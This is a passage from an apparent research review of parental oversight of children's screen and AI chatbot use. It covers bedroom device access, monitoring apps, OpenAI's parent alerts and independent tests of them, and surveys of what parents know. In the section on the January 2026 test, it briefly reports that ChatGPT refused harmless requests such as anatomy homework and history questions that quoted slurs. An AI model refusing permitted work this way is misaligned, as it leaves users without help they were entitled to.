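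### Online harassment and internet access in the bedroom

Khurana, Bleakley and colleagues (2015), in *The Protective Effects of Parental Monitoring and Internet Restriction*, come closer than most researchers to testing whether the location of a screen matters. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 629 Americans aged 12 to 17, along with their parents, about online harassment. They then estimated how strongly parental monitoring and internet restriction were associated with less harassment, and whether the association was mediated by how often adolescents used social networks, their time on computers outside school, or internet access in their bedrooms.

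The association with harassment was 26 times as large for monitoring as for restriction, and the three mediating factors together explained less than half of monitoring's association. Restriction was linked to less harassment only indirectly, through limits on internet access in the bedroom. The pattern was similar for boys and girls and for younger and older adolescents.

The figure of 26 can arise even if the association for monitoring is modest, because the indirect association it is compared with is the product of two others and is usually small. Suppose, using invented numbers, that restriction lowered bedroom access by 0.1 on a standardised scale and that bedroom access raised harassment by 0.1. The indirect association would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in size, and a fairly modest association of 0.26 for monitoring would be 26 times as large.

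*Parenting in a digital age* (Elsaesser, Russell and colleagues, 2017), a review of 23 studies of parents and cyberbullying, grouped Khurana's measure of monitoring with those covering adolescents' "overall whereabouts and activities", separately from studies of how parents supervised internet use. The answers that predicted less harassment came from the adolescents themselves, so they reflected what adolescents believed their parents knew or did.

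As in the early studies of monitoring, such answers may partly reflect what adolescents choose to tell. *Parental Monitoring and Risk Behaviors and Experiences Among High School Students*, based on a 2021 national US survey, acknowledges this about its own measure. On that measure, 86% of students reported high monitoring.

The 26-fold difference is therefore not evidence for either keeping a child's internet use at the kitchen table or installing a monitoring app. The bedroom result is more relevant to ambient visibility because it concerns where a child can go online. But the survey was cross-sectional, and parents who keep the internet out of a bedroom probably differ from other parents in other ways. A bedroom connection also gives a child more time online, not just more privacy. And the harm was harassment by people, whereas a chatbot's harmful replies usually come in a conversation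 the child has chosen to start.

Studies that measured internet supervision more directly have produced conflicting results. Elsaesser and colleagues describe a survey of 2,186 Canadian students in which parents' supervision of internet use was unrelated to either being cyberbullied or cyberbullying others. In another Canadian sample, of 733 adolescents, parents' control and monitoring of online activities were unrelated to online aggression, but adolescents who told their parents more about what they did online were less aggressive. A Danish survey of 3,707 secondary-school students found a lower risk of being cyberbullied among those whose parents kept watch on their internet use. Supervision in such studies can include glancing at a screen, asking questions and checking afterwards, so the Danish result can't be attributed specifically to using the internet in a shared room.

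The associations are also small where they exist. A meta-analysis covered by the same review found correlations of −0.06 between general parental monitoring and being cyberbullied, and −0.07 between monitoring and cyberbullying others. Monitoring would therefore account for about half a per cent of the variation between adolescents in how much they bullied others online (0.07² = 0.0049).

An Australian study of boys at a single-sex school (average age 13.4) found associations in the opposite direction (Speechley and Stuart, 2022). Both "active" and restrictive supervision of the internet were linked to more cybervictimisation, but only under some conditions, depending on how much the boys used the internet and how many connected devices they had at home. "Active" supervision here differs from active monitoring. In Griffith University's account of the study, Speechley contrasts limits on devices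 with an approach based on advice.

Reverse causation could explain this, if parents stepped in because their sons were being bullied. Boys at one school are also a narrow sample. Speechley and Stuart warn against judging supervision without knowing how, when and why parents use it. The study counted the devices in each home but left out the most important fact for ambient visibility, which is whether the boys used them in the living room or in bed.

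### Taking devices out of bedrooms

Children with screens in their bedrooms use them more. In *How parents can affect excessive spending of time on screen-based activities*, a survey of pupils aged 11 and 15, 67% of those with a computer in the bedroom used a computer for at least two hours, compared with 41% of those without one. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other family circumstances, the odds were still 2.25 times as high. *Longitudinal patterns of digital parenting restrictions and adolescent screen use* (2026), which uses data from a large US study of adolescents, calls bedroom access to a device "an important correlate" of self-reported screen use. An earlier version called it "a key contributor", but the later wording is better because children who want more screen time may also press harder for a screen in their room.

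A longer study makes reverse causation less likely. *Private screen access in early adolescence predicts subsequent academic and social impairment* followed children from infancy and recorded whether they had a television or computer in the bedroom at 12, as almost half did. Having one predicted worse academic and social outcomes at 17. But a television has little in common with a chatbot except that a child can use either alone, and lost sleep or homework time could explain the result, rather than the absence of a watching parent.

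The experiments closest to this question changed what children did before bed rather than where they kept their devices. In one, cited in the earlier version of the US paper, adolescents turned their phones off in the hour before bedtime and slept an average of 21 minutes longer a night. Many of those invited refused to take part, which limits the finding because the families who agreed may be those who find it easiest to give up phones at night.

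In *Toddler Screen Use Before Bed and Its Effect on Sleep and Attention*, Pickard, Chu and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 105 families in which some parents removed screens in the hour before bed. Their toddlers slept more efficiently and woke less at night, with small to medium effects. Parents also found the change easy to carry out, though it would probably be harder with a 15-year-old.

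A New Zealand trial may provide better evidence for the ages at which children use chatbots. *The Effect of Prebedtime Behaviors on Sleep Duration and Quality in Children* (Jackson, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence behind bans on screens before bed as weak and sets out a crossover trial for 72 children aged 10 to 14. Each child goes through every condition in a random order, so the researchers can compare each child's sleep across conditions. They planned to measure sleep objectively instead of relying on questionnaires.

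These trials were all about sleep, and none involved a chatbot. They support keeping phones away from children at bedtime more than they support ambient visibility, because a child without a phone at night is not using one in view of a parent. But sleep does matter for chatbot use. The University of Oregon's *Bedtime and electronics are a poor combo for teens, study finds* describes a six-month study of 345 pupils aged 12 to 14 by Khurana and other researchers. It found that pupils who used devices in the hour before bed slept badly, were more tired the next day and then used devices at bedtime even more. An AI companion that always answers could contribute to the same cycle.

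### Smart speakers

A smart speaker in a kitchen comes closest to the old family computer. It stays where the parent puts it, several people use it, and everyone nearby hears both the question and the answer. A parent who is cooking can hear a bad answer and correct it straight away.

Young children may not meet the second condition of ambient visibility, however, because many children in the voice-assistant study that Radesky and colleagues cite thought they could trust the device with a secret. A child who thinks this way may confide in the speaker without considering who else is in the room. The parent then learns something, but the chance of being overheard has not deterred the child. A 14-year-old is more likely to know who can hear the speaker, use it for questions about things like the weather, and ask personal questions on her phone.

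The voice-assistant finding is about what children believe, so it does not show that children who talk to AI aloud in a kitchen come to less harm than children who talk to it alone. Moving the speaker to a bedroom also removes most of its advantage.

### Which chatbot harms a shared room could reduce

Late-night use is the most plausible candidate. In the device data that Maheux and colleagues collected, 39% (16.4 / 42.0) of the 13- and 14-year-olds who used generative AI apps had used them between 10 pm and 4 am. A rule that phones stay in the kitchen overnight would prevent much of this if children obeyed it. Visibility would contribute little because the parents would be asleep, though a child might hesitate to walk past their bedroom to get the phone.

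Sexual role-play is another harm that a shared room might deter, since few teenagers would want to type such a scene beside their mother. But a parent is less likely to notice it than to notice pornography on the old family desktop. A picture on a large monitor was obvious from the doorway, whereas role-play with a chatbot may be only text, and on a phone across the room it looks like any other text. A teenager could also wait until later, so visibility in the evening reduces the total amount of role-play only if the child has no private time to make up for it.

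Most children in Common Sense Media's survey had not told a trusted adult about disturbing chatbot replies they did not ask for. A shared room might also help here, because a child sitting next to a parent could show them the reply and ask about it, or the parent might notice the child's expression. Either seems more likely with a 9-year-old than with a 16-year-old.

The case for shared rooms is weaker for attachment and overtrust, because seeing a child use a chatbot helps only if the parent knows what the conversation is about. A girl who believes that her AI companion loves her may chat to it happily in front of her family, and her parents may be pleased to see her smiling. A boy who lets a chatbot write his essay at the kitchen table appears to be doing his homework.

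To test visibility separately from restriction, researchers would have to give children equal time with a chatbot. They could randomly assign families to allow an hour of use each evening in either the living room or the child's bedroom, with phones put away at night in both groups. They could then compare the groups on sexual content, bad advice and how much the children told their parents. A difference between the groups would be hard to explain by sleep or total use. The studies of bedroom screens can't separate the effect of privacy from that of opportunity, because a child with a screen in the bedroom has more of both.

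### Crowded homes and absent parents

The advice to keep children's chatbot use in the family room assumes a home with a family room, a separate bedroom for the child and a parent who is there when the child goes online. Many homes lack at least one of these. In a small flat where three children share a bedroom, a child using a phone is almost always near somebody else, but often that is a brother or sister, who may tell a parent, keep the secret or join in. Noise in the flat can also lead a child to put on headphones, which prevent others from hearing the chatbot's side of a spoken chat.

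Such a child may have too little privacy. A 14-year-old who wants to ask a chatbot about her body, or about a relative who frightens her, may have nowhere at home to do it unseen. She could wait until everyone is asleep, and constant visibility during the day would then lead to more of the night-time use that worries parents.

Working parents may not be home when their children use chatbots after school. The FBI guide mentioned "latchkey kids", who are at home without a parent after school, as typical of the children who spent long hours online. In Maheux and colleagues' data, about twice as many 13- and 14-year-olds had used an AI app on a weekday between 3 pm and 10 pm as had used one at night, but the figures do not show how much of that use came before a parent got home.

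A parent who works until seven can limit chatbots to the evening, as the parents of Wilcox's informant did with the family computer. But a child who needs a chatbot for homework would then have to wait until seven to start, and the parent would have to trust that the phone went unused all afternoon. A parent who works nights could use this rule only if a grandparent or another adult was at home. The supervising adult also has to be able to see the child, so working from home behind a closed door is not enough.

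## Active monitoring: reading chats, monitoring software and parent alerts

A parent who was away when a child used a chatbot can still find out what the child asked, if a record exists and the parent checks it. A mother might read her 12-year-old's chat history every Sunday with the child beside her. A father might secretly install an app that alerts him only when it detects trouble. Both are active monitoring, but they differ in how much the parent sees, whether the child knows, and whether the parent checks routinely or only after a warning sign.

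### Kinds of active monitoring

| What the parent sees | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of the chats | Every question and reply, and slow changes such as growing attachment | Chats the child has deleted or had elsewhere |
| Topic summary | That the child has been asking about dieting, for example | The child's wording and the chatbot's replies |
| Time spent | Heavy or late-night use | What the chats were about |
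| Alerts only | That a system has judged the child may be in danger | Everything the system did not flag |

Reading full chats gives a parent the most information, but it also exposes the most private material, and a teenager who chats for an hour a day produces more text than most parents will read. Time records are crude but work well for detecting compulsive use, because two hours of chatting at 3 am is a problem whatever the subject. With alerts, the parent reads none of the chats and relies on a company to decide what is serious.

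A child may know about only part of the monitoring. A 14-year-old might know that an app on her phone limits her screen time but not that it also scans her messages. The scanning can then inform her parents but can't deter her.

Routine checks can find trouble that nobody suspected, but they also intrude on many harmless conversations. A parent who checks only after a warning sign, such as a cut on the child's arm, intrudes less but starts later. Researchers seldom ask parents which they do, even though reverse causation, where a child's troubles prompt the checks, is a bigger problem if most parents check only when they are worried.

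### Checking compared with restriction and talk

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *A chain mediation model reveals the association between parental mediation and smartphone addiction*, surveyed 5,841 Chinese middle-school pupils with an average age of 13. Pupils rated separately how often their parents talked with them about phone use, restricted it, and monitored it, for example by checking emails and website visits. They also answered 11 questions about smartphone addiction, such as whether they always wanted to use the phone for a little longer.

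| Parents' strategy | Correlation with addiction | Coefficient | Standard deviation of the strategy's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking (active mediation) | −0.19 | −0.12 | 0.87 |
| Restriction | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Monitoring | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Pupils whose parents talked more had lower addiction scores, and those whose parents restricted or monitored more had higher ones. The associations for monitoring and restriction were both weak and nearly the same size. A difference of one standard deviation in monitoring went with a difference of about 0.12 in addiction score (0.29 × 0.41), compared with about 0.10 for restriction (0.10 × 0.95). The coefficient for monitoring is about three times as large because it is the difference in addiction score for each extra point on a five-point scale. Pupils varied much less in how closely their parents monitored them, so a whole point of monitoring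 is an unusually large difference. Monitoring accounts for about 3% of the variation in addiction scores (0.17² ≈ 0.03).

Chen and colleagues suggest that monitoring makes teenagers feel controlled and distrusted, so they look to their phones for the freedom and closeness they lack. Their figures give this limited support. Unmet psychological needs accounted for about 14% of the association between monitoring and phone addiction, and unmet needs leading to fear of missing out accounted for another 6%. Because the survey was cross-sectional, reverse causation could account for much of the remaining 80%, since parents have good reason to check the phone of a child who can't stop using it.

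The researchers also estimated each strategy's association in a separate model. Parents who restricted more tended to monitor more, so the figure for monitoring may include some of the association with restriction. The sample description is also puzzling, because the researchers report drawing two classes from the seventh and eighth grades at each of three schools, and those classes could hardly have held 6,000 pupils.

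Another Chinese study, *Associations between parental mediation and adolescents' internet addiction*, found the same pattern for monitoring and talk, with stronger associations in early adolescence than in the middle teens. By contrast, *The Effect of Parental Control on Cyber-Victimization in Adolescence* found that teenagers whose parents supervised or restricted their internet use took fewer risks online, although the association was small for supervision and very small for restriction.

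The studies may disagree because they measured different outcomes. Parents can easily see that a child is always on the phone, and may respond by monitoring. They are less likely to notice risky behaviour online, so they have less reason to start monitoring because of it.

Findings on age also conflict. *Exploring the Impact of Perceived Parental Oversight on Problematic Smartphone Use*, based on a survey of 1,673 people aged 10 to 18 in Taiwan, linked strict surveillance to less smartphone addiction at ages 10 to 12. The benefit faded with age, and those aged 16 to 18 did better when parents supported their autonomy. This fits the common view that younger children accept more checking, but the paper uses "restrictive monitoring" and "restrictive mediation" interchangeably, so the benefit may come from rules rather than checking. All four studies concern phones or the internet in general,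 and none measured the checking of chatbot conversations.

### Evaluations of monitoring software

Monitoring software checks what parents don't have time to check themselves. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 American parents who paid for MMGuardian, an app that scans a child's text messages, web browsing and social media. The app alerts the parent when its algorithm finds a possible sign of suicide risk, and the parents were surveyed within two weeks of such an alert. Their children were 14 on average, and about two-thirds were already receiving mental health treatment.

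For 32% of the parents, the alert was the first they had heard of a possible risk of suicide or self-harm. About 70% read it within five minutes. Most then responded roughly as a clinician would want, telling the child they loved them and trying to learn more, and 76% asked directly about suicidal thoughts. About a third locked up or removed dangerous items at home. Few punished the child, though nearly a third limited access to the phone, which a child could take as a punishment for being unwell.

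Most parents (62%) thought the alert had improved their relationship with the child, and 35% saw no effect. But about a quarter thought it had damaged the child's trust in them. Burke and colleagues suggest that such damage is more likely when the child did not know how much the app would report. They asked only the parents, so the children may have judged the effects differently.

The study provides little evidence of how accurate the alerts are. MMGuardian deliberately makes them very sensitive, and slang or messages about another person trigger some of them. The researchers had no access to the algorithm, and nobody had independently validated it. They also excluded parents who felt no concern after reading the alert, which removed many of the likely false alarms. The remaining parents had received an average of about 15 suicide alerts each since subscribing.

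*Assessing parent privacy awareness and coping appraisals* summarises audits which found that many parental-control apps contain third-party tracking code. Some hide that they are running, take screenshots remotely, listen in on calls or intercept messages. A parent who installs such an app to protect a child from a chatbot company's data collection may add another company that collects the child's data.

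*A matter of child monitoring* describes a small study in which six parents, five experts and 14 pre-teens discussed parental controls. The participants thought the tools did little to teach children about online safety. The paper also reports that few parents adopt these apps, whereas Burke and colleagues cite a 2020 figure of 72% for parents' use of parental-control tools. That figure covers tools that limit phone use as well as those that report on it, which may explain part of the gap.

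These evaluations show that an alert can reach a parent quickly and start a conversation, and that the apps themselves pose privacy risks. None of them compared harm among children with and without the software, so whether it reduces harm remains untested.

### Adolescents with depression

The case for checking is stronger when a child is already at risk, partly because parents can't count on the child to tell them. Burke and colleagues cite research in which 35% to 43% of young people with a history of suicidal thoughts or self-injury had never told their parents.

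Burke and colleagues also summarise several studies that followed young people over time. In a birth cohort of more than 6,000, closer parental monitoring predicted less self-harm. Another study found that suicidal thoughts improved more over 12 months of treatment when parents monitored more closely. In a third, adolescents whose parents monitored them less were more likely to start injuring themselves within a year. These findings concern parental monitoring in general, so they support staying close to a child in difficulty but do not show whether reading the child's chats adds anything.

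*Social Media Use and Monitoring for Adolescents With Depression* (Biernesser, Montano and colleagues, 2020) looks more directly at parents' checking, though of social media rather than AI chats. In 2013 and 2014, the researchers interviewed 23 patients aged 13 to 20 who were in treatment for depression in Pittsburgh, and 23 parents. One mother had wanted her daughter to have no accounts, but changed her mind after realising that the posts were sometimes "the only window you have into your kid's emotions". The posts gave her openings for conversations that "school was fine" did not. Another parent learned only later that their daughter had kept an account with pictures of cutting before a suicide attempt.

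The adolescents accepted parents' checks more readily when they had agreed on the method, and one said that giving a parent the passwords had led to more open conversation. Some resented parents going through their phones without permission, and in some families restrictions led to secret accounts. Checking could also make what adolescents wrote less informative. One parent thought her daughter wrote little about her depression on Facebook because her grandparents, aunts and uncles would read it.

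When a depressed teenager confides in a chatbot, the chat may be a fuller record than any of these posts because it seems to have no audience. That makes it more useful to a worried parent but also more private. Biernesser and colleagues recommend that clinicians help the family agree on an approach. The interviews are too few and too old to show which agreement would work best for chatbots.

### How OpenAI's parent alerts work

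ChatGPT's parent alerts let a parent learn of a danger without reading the child's chats. OpenAI's *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025), the announcement of the company's parental controls, and OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, its help page, describe the process. For self-harm it works as follows:

1. The parent and the teenager link their accounts. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. Alerts are on by default, but it can take a few hours before the system is able to send any.
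2. Automated systems look for signs in the teenager's conversations that the teenager might be thinking about self-harm.
3. When the systems detect a possible danger, a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation.
4. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or a notification on the phone, depending on the parent's settings.
5. The parent receives a brief description of the type of concern, with sources of support where available. The alert contains no part of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff will not provide the transcript.

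An OpenAI representative quoted in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) said the company had committed to sending alerts in less than an hour. The help page warns that alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does, OpenAI tells the parent, but the alerts stop.

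On 13 July 2026 OpenAI extended the alerts to cover linked teenagers whose accounts it bans for violent activity. The company says it intends these alerts to be narrow, excluding fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger and abstract questions. According to 24matins' *ChatGPT va prévenir les parents si un ado est exclu pour violence* (2026), the parent receives a message about an important update to the child's account.

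A violence alert therefore tells parents about a decision OpenAI has already made, and according to the help page, the review behind it may differ from the review for self-harm. If a boy writes angrily about a classmate but stays within the rules, he keeps his account and his parents hear nothing. The alerts also don't cover most of the harms that worry researchers. A girl who falls in love with a chatbot persona, or talks to it until dawn, triggers no alert unless something she writes also suggests one of the listed dangers.

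### The January 2026 test

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) tested which conversations produce an alert. They assembled prompts in the voices of children of different ages, but no children took part. Adult researchers entered the prompts into the ordinary ChatGPT website through a child account with parental controls on, and watched the email inbox of the linked parent account.

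The prompts covered seven categories of risk:

| Category | Did the parent receive alerts? |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | Sometimes, and more often than in any other category |
| Pornography | Sometimes |
| Health advice | Sometimes |
| Privacy violations, such as finding someone's address | Never |
| Fraud | Never |
| Hate speech | Never |
| Malware | Never |

The alerts that came were quick. A conversation that began with a question about a big firecracker for a science project produced an alert after four minutes. Another, about feeling sad for weeks and wanting pills that might help, produced one after 12 minutes. A conversation that began by asking how to find out where a schoolmate lived produced no alert.

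Ersoz and colleagues call the alerts selective and warn that parents may feel too secure about the other four categories. The alerts parents received were selective, but the gaps are not necessarily malfunctions, because OpenAI had announced alerts for self-harm but not for fraud or malware. The alerts about pornography are harder to explain because they went beyond what the company had announced. The researchers could see only the inbox, so they could not tell whether a missing alert reflected company policy, a detection failure or an undelivered email.

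They also recorded ChatGPT's on-screen responses. It gave few inappropriate answers, and fewer than two older models did. Most of those answers involved health advice or mild sexual content. ChatGPT also refused some harmless requests, including anatomy homework and history questions that quoted slurs. Parents did not learn of these refusals. Even when the child saw a safety warning, the parent did not always get an alert.

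The test has other weaknesses. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the initial prompts, and no specialist in child development checked whether they sounded like real children. ChatGPT 5 did most of the grading of ChatGPT's answers, although people audited part of its work. The alert results do not depend on that grading, because they record only whether an email arrived. The study also covered one product at one time, and OpenAI has since changed that product.

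### Changes to ChatGPT and a second test

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for ages 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* explains that the system places users in this version automatically if they give an age in that range or if it estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI also added alerts about disordered eating, which go through human review as self-harm alerts do. Parents still receive alerts only if they have linked their account to the teenager's, even when the teenager was placed in this version automatically.

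*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, reports worse results than the January test. The institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. On more than a dozen newly linked accounts, testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, in some cases for up to an hour, and received no alerts. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects.

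Tech Times UK reports two alerts across 450 prompts. Psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of those prompts warranted a crisis resource such as a helpline number. A helpline number is appropriate for many teenagers who are not in acute distress, and OpenAI's reviewers look for something more serious before they contact a parent, so the figures do not mean that the system caught two emergencies out of 251. Still, most parents would expect an alert after an hour of explicit talk about suicide.

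*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the result, saying that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. The institute replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours. OpenAI says linking can take "several hours", so this doesn't settle the matter, but a repeat test on accounts linked a week earlier could. *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (ABC News, 2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies. The institute says it has full editorial independence, and its verdict here was not favourable to OpenAI.

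The institute suspects that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. This might explain why Ersoz and colleagues received alerts within minutes, if they had already used their child account for many worrying conversations. Using history could reduce false alarms, because a single dark message may be a joke or a song lyric. But it would miss a teenager who turns to ChatGPT for the first time in a crisis.

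### False alarms and missed cases

A system can be right about nearly every teenager and still send mostly false alarms, because acute danger is rare. In an invented example, 500 of 100,000 teenagers are in acute danger. The system catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- True alerts: 500 × 0.80 = 400
- False alerts: 99,500 × 0.01 = 995
- Share of alerts that are true: 400 / (400 + 995) ≈ 29%

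The system raised no alerts for 99% of the safe teenagers, yet about seven in ten of its alerts were false. It also missed 100 teenagers in danger. The next table changes one part of the example at a time, again with invented numbers.

| Version | True alerts | False alerts | Share true | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 400 | 995 | 29% | 100 |
| More sensitive system: catches 95%, wrongly flags 3% | 475 | 2,985 | 14% | 25 |
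| Original system plus reviewers who dismiss 90% of false alerts and 5% of true ones | 380 | about 100 | 79% | 120 |
| Original system used only for 10,000 high-risk teenagers, of whom 500 are in danger | 400 | 95 | 81% | 100 |

The more sensitive system finds 75 more teenagers in danger but sends 1,990 more false alerts, about 27 for each extra teenager found. Human review makes the alerts far more reliable, but reviewers must read private material about 1,395 teenagers, most of whom are safe, and in this example they wrongly dismiss alerts about 20 who are in danger. The last row gives another reason monitoring may suit adolescents with depression better than teenagers in general. The same software's alerts are correct much more often when more of the monitored children are in danger.

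OpenAI has said it would rather alert a parent by mistake than stay silent. That is reasonable for suicide risk, since a missed case can end in death and a false alarm may lead only to an awkward conversation. A false alarm can do more harm if a frightened parent takes away the phone, or if the teenager decides never to mention low mood to a chatbot or a parent again. Parents also learn to ignore alerts after repeated false alarms.

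What an alert contains affects how a parent handles a false alarm. Parents using MMGuardian could review what had triggered the alert and sometimes saw at once that it was slang. ChatGPT's alerts leave out the conversation to protect the teenager's privacy, so a parent has to ask the teenager what happened. Burke and colleagues found that about a quarter of parents did not ask directly about suicidal thoughts, even though they were worried.

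When the system misses a case, parents get no warning and may also take the silence as a sign that their child is fine. A mother who would once have asked about her son's bad week may assume that ChatGPT would have sent her an alert if it were serious. If she relies on alerts instead of asking, her son could be worse off than without the system.

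## What parents notice and what they miss

Parent alerts cover only a few dangers, so parents have to notice most other problems themselves. In *What Parents Can See*, Thomas Berkane and colleagues study which uses of AI companions parents notice by comparing what parents and teenagers write about them on Reddit. They found that parents write most about sexual content, while teenagers write most about emotional support.

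### What parents and teenagers post about AI companions

Berkane and colleagues began with 3.2 million posts, written between January 2023 and July 2026 in six parenting communities and two for teenagers. They removed deleted posts, duplicates and very short posts, then searched the rest for the names of chatbots and for words such as "bot". A language model picked out the posts that named a companion app or described someone using any AI for company, emotional support, sexual role-play or therapy. Posts about using an assistant only for homework did not count. This left 1,489 posts from the teenagers' communities and 139 from the parenting ones.

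The researchers then drew up 20 labels for kinds of use, risks, benefits and parents' responses. They started from categories in earlier studies and revised them while reading 269 posts. A second language model applied the labels to all 1,628 posts, and a post could get several labels or none.

To check the labelling, two people independently labelled another 100 posts. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. For example, if two people each apply a label to 20% of posts and agree on 90% of all posts, chance agreement would be 0.2² + 0.8² = 68%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69. The model agreed closely with the final human labels on sexual content as a risk (0.85) and on attachment and dependence (0.84), but less closely on emotional support as a benefit (0.57).

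| What the post mentions | Parents' posts | Teenagers' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or personal advice | 19% | 31% |
| Use for romance or sex | 36% | 25% |
| Risk: sexual or age-inappropriate content | 47% | 6% |
| Risk: attachment and dependence | 16% | 19% |
| Benefit: emotional support | 5% | 27% |

Labelling errors probably don't explain the gap in the last row. Errors made at the same rate in both groups would shrink the gap. For example, if the model caught 70% of true cases and wrongly labelled 5% of the others, a true gap of 25 points would appear as about 16. Error rates could still differ between the groups, because parents write more vaguely. They named a specific platform in 45% of posts, compared with 67% for teenagers.

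The two groups also described the same uses differently. Parents who wrote about romantic or sexual chats mostly reported finding explicit messages, whereas some teenagers wrote about dating or falling in love with a character. Teenagers often mentioned loneliness in posts about emotional support, but parents hardly ever did. Some teenagers objected to what chatbots told them about the ideal body, a worry that no parent raised.

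### How a chat comes to a parent's attention

Berkane and colleagues explain the split with two "visibility filters": whether a use leaves a trace outside the chat, and whether it stands out to a parent who comes across it. These work better as alternative routes to a parent's attention than as successive tests, which is how the paper's discussion presents them. For example, a sexual chat may leave no trace outside the log and still alarm a parent who opens it.

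Parents can notice hours of nightly use without reading the conversations. They may find the child awake with the phone or struggle to wake the child for school. This would explain why parents mention attachment and dependence almost as often as teenagers do. But parents mostly describe the long hours and say less about the child's feelings for the chatbot.

Sexual role-play may take only a few minutes and leave no sign that a parent would notice in passing, but a parent who skims the log will probably stop at it. A parent may miss venting about a friend either way, because it can be brief and reads like any other conversation.

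Applied to three ways of finding out, the filters suggest the following. Berkane and colleagues did not test these predictions.

| Case | Shared room | Log check | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of nightly use | Little, if the child waits until the parents are asleep | Yes, if the log shows times | Perhaps, since many teenagers see the problem themselves |
| Sexual role-play | Rarely, because a parent sees only typing | Yes, unless the child has deleted it | Unlikely, unless the parent brings it up |
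| Venting about a friend | No, it looks like any other typing | The words are there but easy to skip | The best chance, if the child wants to talk about it |

The Reddit posts can't show whether parents learn more from keeping AI use in shared rooms or from checking logs. Supervision appeared in 37% of the parents' posts, but that label covers both practices, as Zhang and colleagues' category did. Most of these parents described reading logs. Only four of the 139 posts described using an AI companion together with a child.

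Some parents did notice emotional use in a log. One found that her daughter had asked a chatbot what to do when she and her friends fight. Another searched a child's phone after an incident of self-harm and discovered a companion app. Parents can therefore notice emotional use in ordinary-looking chats, but they may need a reason to read them closely.

### Noticing is different from disapproving

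Parents may also leave emotional support out of their posts because they don't see it as a benefit. Teenagers wrote 468 posts about using AI for emotional support or advice and 403 that named emotional support as a benefit, or 86 benefit posts for every 100 about use. Parents wrote 27 posts about this use and 7 that named the benefit, or 26 for every 100. A post could have one label without the other, but the difference suggests that many parents knew about the emotional use and did not welcome it.

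Sexual content shows a similar pattern. Parents raised it as a risk about seven times as often as teenagers, but mentioned romantic or sexual use only about one and a half times as often. Much of the sevenfold gap must therefore come from how the two groups judge such chats, and teenagers who enjoy them have little reason to call them a risk.

Another problem is that parents usually post on Reddit after a discovery or a crisis, or when they want advice. A mother who reads her son's log, sees him complaining about a friend and thinks nothing of it has no reason to post. Few parents would write about such chats even if they all knew about them, so the absence of these chats from Reddit doesn't show that parents missed them.

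The two sets of posts also concern different children. Parents wrote about children of any age, including some aged four and five, while the teenagers' communities are meant for teenagers, although nobody checks ages. A parent of a five-year-old is unlikely to describe a child confiding in a chatbot about a break-up. Because the parents and teenagers come from different families, a parent's post cannot be compared with an account from that parent's own child.

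The small number of parents' posts matters less for the largest differences between parents and teenagers. If the 139 posts were a random sample, the 5% that named emotional support as a benefit would imply a true figure of about 2% to 10%, far below the teenagers' 27%. The 16% for attachment and dependence would imply a true figure of about 10% to 22%, so the two groups may not differ on it.

None of these percentages measures how common a use is among children. For example, the 31% figure for emotional support or advice is a share of teenagers' posts that were chosen because they mentioned companions or social uses of AI. Surveys give a better idea of what teenagers do and what their parents know.

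### What parents know about their own teenagers

McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, each paired with a parent. Of the teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots. The parents answered as follows when Pew Research Center asked whether, as far as they knew, their teenager ever did:

| Parent's answer | Share of parents |
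|---|---|
| Yes | 51% |
| No | 18% |
| Not sure | 28% |
| Parent had not heard of chatbots | 4% |

The 13-point gap sets a minimum for how many parents don't know their teenager uses chatbots. Even if every parent who answered yes was right, about 13% of the pairs would include a teenager who uses chatbots and a parent who did not say so, or about a fifth of the teenagers who use them (13 / 64). The true share would be higher if some parents wrongly answered yes, because more users would then have parents who did not say so. Pew surveyed parents and teenagers in pairs but published only the totals. The true share could be calculated if Pew published how the answers matched within families.

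Only 18% of parents in Pew's survey would be OK with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and 58% would not. It was the only use on Pew's list that a majority rejected. McClain and colleagues found that 12% of teenagers had used chatbots this way and 16% had used them for casual conversation. Pew did not ask parents whether their own teenager used a chatbot for emotional support, so the survey can't show how many parents don't know about it. The parents' disapproval fits the idea that parents on Reddit knew about some emotional use but did not count it as a benefit, and it also gives teenagers a reason not to mention such use to their parents.

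Most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice don't tell anyone. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. Of the 184 who had asked a chatbot for such advice, 63% had told nobody, 28% had told a friend and 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. At most about one in six had therefore told a parent, though some parents may have found out without being told. Disclosure did not differ significantly by age, but the group was too small to rule out a real difference between 13-year-olds and 20-year-olds.

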